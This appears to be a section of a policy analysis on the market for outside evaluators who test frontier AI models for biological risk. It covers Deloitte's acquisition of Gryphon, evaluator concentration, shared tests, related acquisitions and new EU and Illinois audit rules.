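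Deloitte's commercial ties to OpenAI look weaker. Fortune's *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini* (2026) lists the consultancies that OpenAI chose that February to help sell its new platform for AI agents, and Deloitte is not among them. Deloitte does use OpenAI's models, but being one customer among many is a much weaker tie than an alliance to sell the product. The National CIO Review's *Deloitte Accelerates Claude Expansion Amid Government Refund Controversy* reports that Deloitte disclosed using OpenAI's technology, supplied through Microsoft, to draft a report for the Australian government.

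Before the sale, AI developers already paid the Gryphon team and had control over testing and publication. Deloitte's alliance with Anthropic was a new tie. The sale put the people who test Claude inside a company that sells it, though Deloitte might well have formed the alliance without buying Gryphon.

### Publishing under the evaluator's own name

Anthropic asked Deloitte's red-teamers for a detailed report on whether releasing the models without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. Anthropic summarized the findings on both models in three sentences in its section on the red-teaming. There are good reasons to keep most of such a report secret, but Deloitte could have published a short verdict in its own words without revealing anything dangerous.

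SecureBio has made more of its work public. It published a paper on its virology test that included the experts' average score. Several developers use the test, so a reader can compare a developer's reported score with a figure the developer did not supply. Deloitte's 33 questions also have a human baseline, from an experiment in the summer of 2024, but in the card Anthropic reports only how many questions each model answered better than the experts.

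METR has gone further than Deloitte. It reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models, and gave its own opinion of Anthropic's reasoning, whereas Deloitte supplied evidence for a conclusion that Anthropic drew. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance, which they also regard as the best that anyone in AI currently achieves. Three of these authors work at METR, so their assessment is not neutral.

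When an evaluator publishes under its own name, readers can check the developer's summary against the evaluator's account, which they could not do with Deloitte's report on Opus 4. But Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators still depend on companies' goodwill for access to models and sometimes for funding.

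## Concentration among evaluators of biological risk

A conflict of interest at one evaluator matters less if a developer or regulator can easily turn to another. How easily they can do so depends on how concentrated the market is. Concentration can mean that there are few suppliers, that several developers rely on the same supplier or test, or that evaluators belong to large firms that do other business with AI developers. One kind can exist without another. For example, ten evaluators could all use the same test, or one nonprofit could evaluate every developer's models and do no other business with them.

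Deloitte's purchase of Gryphon directly affected only who owns the evaluators. The number of suppliers stayed the same because Deloitte took over an existing team. The sale would have left the market with one fewer supplier if Deloitte had already had a rival team or would otherwise have built one, but nothing public suggests either. The sale also did not push more developers towards the same test.

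### Who the evaluators are

System cards contain no market shares and rarely list fees, so the best guide to the market is which evaluators the developers name. The table draws on Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. The entry for Faculty, a British AI company, relies on press reports. An asterisk marks evaluators that have worked for more than one developer.

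| Evaluator | Owner | Task | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte* | Deloitte | Graded an uplift trial; helped develop long-form tasks | Anthropic; OpenAI through Gryphon's old questions |
| SecureBio* | Independent nonprofit | Virology questions, design tasks, assessments before release | Anthropic, OpenAI and others |
| Signature Science | Not named in the cards | Helped develop long-form tasks | Anthropic |
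| Dyno Therapeutics* | Biotechnology company | Prediction and design tasks | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Faculty* | Accenture, since 2026 | AI safety work; no biological test confirmed | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| UK AI Security Institute* | UK government | Chemical risk for Anthropic; ease of monitoring a model for OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| US AI Safety Institute | US government | Chemical risk | Anthropic |

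The true number is probably higher. Anthropic also used panels of outside specialists on Mythos 5.1 without naming them all, and the government institutes may do biological work that these cards don't describe.

If developers depend too heavily on any one evaluator, it is SecureBio rather than Deloitte. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in model cards or risk frameworks. SecureBio licenses tests to several developers and has a research contract with the US government's AI testing centre. It is also part of a contract to supply biological tests to the EU's AI Office.

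SecureBio has no consulting business to protect, but besides testing models, it gave developers training data and lists of dangerous topics to filter out of their own data. Several leading models incorporate that work, so SecureBio could assess a model whose safeguards it helped design.

### When developers share a test

Suppose a test has a one-in-ten chance of missing a real danger because of a flaw. Two developers using separate tests with unrelated flaws would both miss the danger one time in a hundred, but if they shared a test, both would miss it one time in ten. The average number of misses is the same either way, but with separate tests, a developer whose test detects the danger can warn the other.

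SecureBio's virology test, which the Frontier Model Forum distributes among the major labs, is the clearest example of a shared test. Anthropic compares its models with the average score of 36 expert virologists. OpenAI uses 31%, its estimate, based on the same virologists, of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. If those virologists were unrepresentative, both comparisons would be inaccurate.

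An error in that baseline would now matter only if it were very large. GPT-6 Astra would belong below OpenAI's threshold only if the expert figure were almost 25 points too low, and even then the error would only have made OpenAI too cautious.

A shared error is more worrying in a test that reassures people. Dyno supplied OpenAI with a task that measures skill in biological design using a harmless virus from gene therapy. Astra scored 0.528, below the provisional threshold of 0.600, and OpenAI gave this as one reason for not applying its highest risk level for biology. Anthropic uses a similar Dyno task with different data and instructions. If Dyno's tasks measure dangerous design skills poorly, both developers could be falsely reassured. But neither relies on Dyno alone, and OpenAI's other three tests at that level supported the same conclusion.

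Sharing tests also helps outsiders compare models from different companies, and one developer may find a fault that affects the others. Anthropic plans to stop using one of SecureBio's DNA design tests because the automatic grading may reject approaches that would work and pass some that wouldn't. OpenAI's Astra card includes results from what appears to be a related SecureBio test, and because Anthropic published its doubts, OpenAI can check whether they apply to that test too.

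### Why there are so few

Expertise is the most obvious barrier to entering this field. An evaluator needs questions that are hard for specialists, and needs other specialists to answer them to provide a baseline for a model's score. OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with PhDs to set the human baseline for one of its laboratory tests and 12 for another. Few people know both biological weapons and laboratory virology well, and biodefence agencies want to hire them too.

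An evaluator also has to protect its tests and findings. SecureBio says in *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* that it keeps some tasks private and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on the tasks it shares. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have seen them in training. SecureBio gives developers only summary scores, so they can't tune a model to particular questions, and it withholds findings that could help an attacker. A new evaluator would need similar arrangements before a developer could sensibly trust it.

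Developers also limit how long evaluators can test unreleased models. SecureBio had access to test versions of GPT-5.5 only from 2 to 9 April 2026. The UK government's institute had too little time with Astra for an in-depth study and could not complete its tests of how easy the model is to monitor when it works as an agent.

A company that specialised in grading human uplift trials would also have had very few potential customers in the summer of 2025. That July, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a table comparing seven developers. It listed an uplift trial only for Anthropic, which Deloitte had graded, and "None" for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. OpenAI had run uplift trials with Gryphon's help in 2024, so the table presumably covers only more recent models. It also can't include trials that developers kept secret.

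Weak demand probably did more than any acquisition to keep the number of evaluators low. Demand seems to have grown since. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two uplift trials, OpenAI refers to its own laboratory uplift studies, and SecureBio's AI team tripled in size during 2025.

### Other purchases

The closest parallel to the Gryphon sale is Accenture's purchase of Faculty, which the consulting firm agreed to in January 2026, according to Faculty (2026). Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) reported that about 400 staff would join Accenture and that Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, would become Accenture's chief technology officer. The companies didn't disclose terms, but Consultancy.uk's *Accenture swoops for UK start-up Faculty amid AI services pivot* (2026) put Faculty's value at more than $1 billion. JBizNews'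 *Accenture Acquires AI Leader Faculty, Appoints New CTO* reports that the sale has since closed.

Faculty works with both OpenAI and Anthropic on AI safety, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition*. But that work was only part of a much broader business, which had more than 250 customers and mostly built AI systems for them. Accenture, like Deloitte, seems to have wanted the whole company, with the safety work as an extra.

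The two deals created similar conflicts of interest. OpenAI chose Accenture as one of the consultancies to help sell its agent platform, so Accenture has a commercial interest in the success of a developer that Faculty advises on safety. Deloitte has a similar interest in Anthropic's success. The conflict over biological testing is less clear, because Faculty might not do any.

In March 2026 OpenAI also agreed to acquire Promptfoo, a start-up whose tools find security problems in AI systems, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). OpenAI said more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used the tools, and it planned to build the technology into its agent platform. The purchase would leave customers who use Promptfoo to check OpenAI's products relying on a tool that OpenAI owns. OpenAI promised to keep developing the open-source version.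 This helps because outsiders can inspect the code, but OpenAI would still decide what goes into it.

The software company Red Hat has bought Chatterbox Labs, which works on the security of AI agents. With the Gryphon sale, that makes four deals, two by consultancies and two by technology companies. The deals suggest that large firms want AI testing skills to support their other products and services. Gryphon is the only clear case in biological evaluation, so they don't show a trend in that field. An AI developer buying SecureBio would be far more serious than any of these deals, because other developers would then depend on a competitor for some of their main tests.

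### Whether large owners weaken oversight

A large owner can have a stake in test results even without a formal alliance like Deloitte's with Anthropic. A consultancy that expects to install AI systems for hundreds of clients has reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult with the companies that make them. It may also drop a small testing team that brings in little money or exposes the firm to lawsuits. If the team's specialists then moved to other work, the market would have one fewer supplier even without another acquisition.

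On the other hand, testing is irregular work, and a large owner can keep a team together between jobs. For example, Anthropic ran no new uplift trial for Claude Opus 4.1. A small firm that had hired graders expecting one might have had to lay them off, whereas Deloitte could move its staff to government contracts. Large firms can also more easily pay for secure offices and computer systems. The long-form tasks that Deloitte helped develop have also lasted. Anthropic was still using them when it tested Mythos 5.1, more than a year after Opus 4.

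SecureBio's growth weakens the argument that specialists need a corporate parent. It has a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, which once funded Gryphon) and income from licences and government contracts. Developers pay for some of its assessments, and it discloses which. But grants can end, and relying on one large funder is also risky.

A large owner helps an evaluator survive but makes its results less credible. That loss of credibility matters more when there are few other evaluators to choose from. If there were ten capable evaluators, a developer could give the most sensitive judgements to one with no stake in its products. With only a handful, avoiding every conflict of interest may mean going without the best-qualified team.

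### How law may change demand

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to providers of general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risk. It requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A company is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it was unable to appoint a qualified evaluator. The shortage of evaluators makes the second exemption easier to claim.

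Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, goes further on audits. From 2028, it requires developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of such models. The auditor's pay can't depend on the findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no other US AI law requires outside audits, although members of Congress are considering them in a draft federal bill.

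Under the Illinois law, auditors check whether a developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that they also assess the developer's internal controls. The law doesn't require anyone to test a model for biological risk, but the framework has to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If a developer promises an outside biological evaluation, an auditor will check whether it happened. This may bring evaluators some more work, but most of the new demand will be for auditors.

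The law may worsen the shortage at first. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that the rules on competence and independence will significantly limit the pool of auditors in the short term. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

*Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025) reported that the accounting firms Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing to sell assurance for AI systems, and *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* (Bramwell, 2025) reported that KPMG had launched its own service. Pragasen Morgan of EY warned that none of the four was ready to give complete assurance of an AI model, partly because of the potential liability if the model failed. These services are mainly for companies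 that use AI, so they don't yet add to the supply of biological evaluators.

In August, Deloitte (2026) expanded its own service, which combines assurance with advice on adopting AI. Gryphon's former staff should help it meet the Illinois test of competence more easily than most accounting firms could. It is less certain whether Deloitte could audit Anthropic, because the law's list of definitions doesn't include "financial interest". Deloitte's alliance with Anthropic might not disqualify it if the phrase covers only investments such as shares, but probably would if the phrase also covers income from selling Claude-based services.
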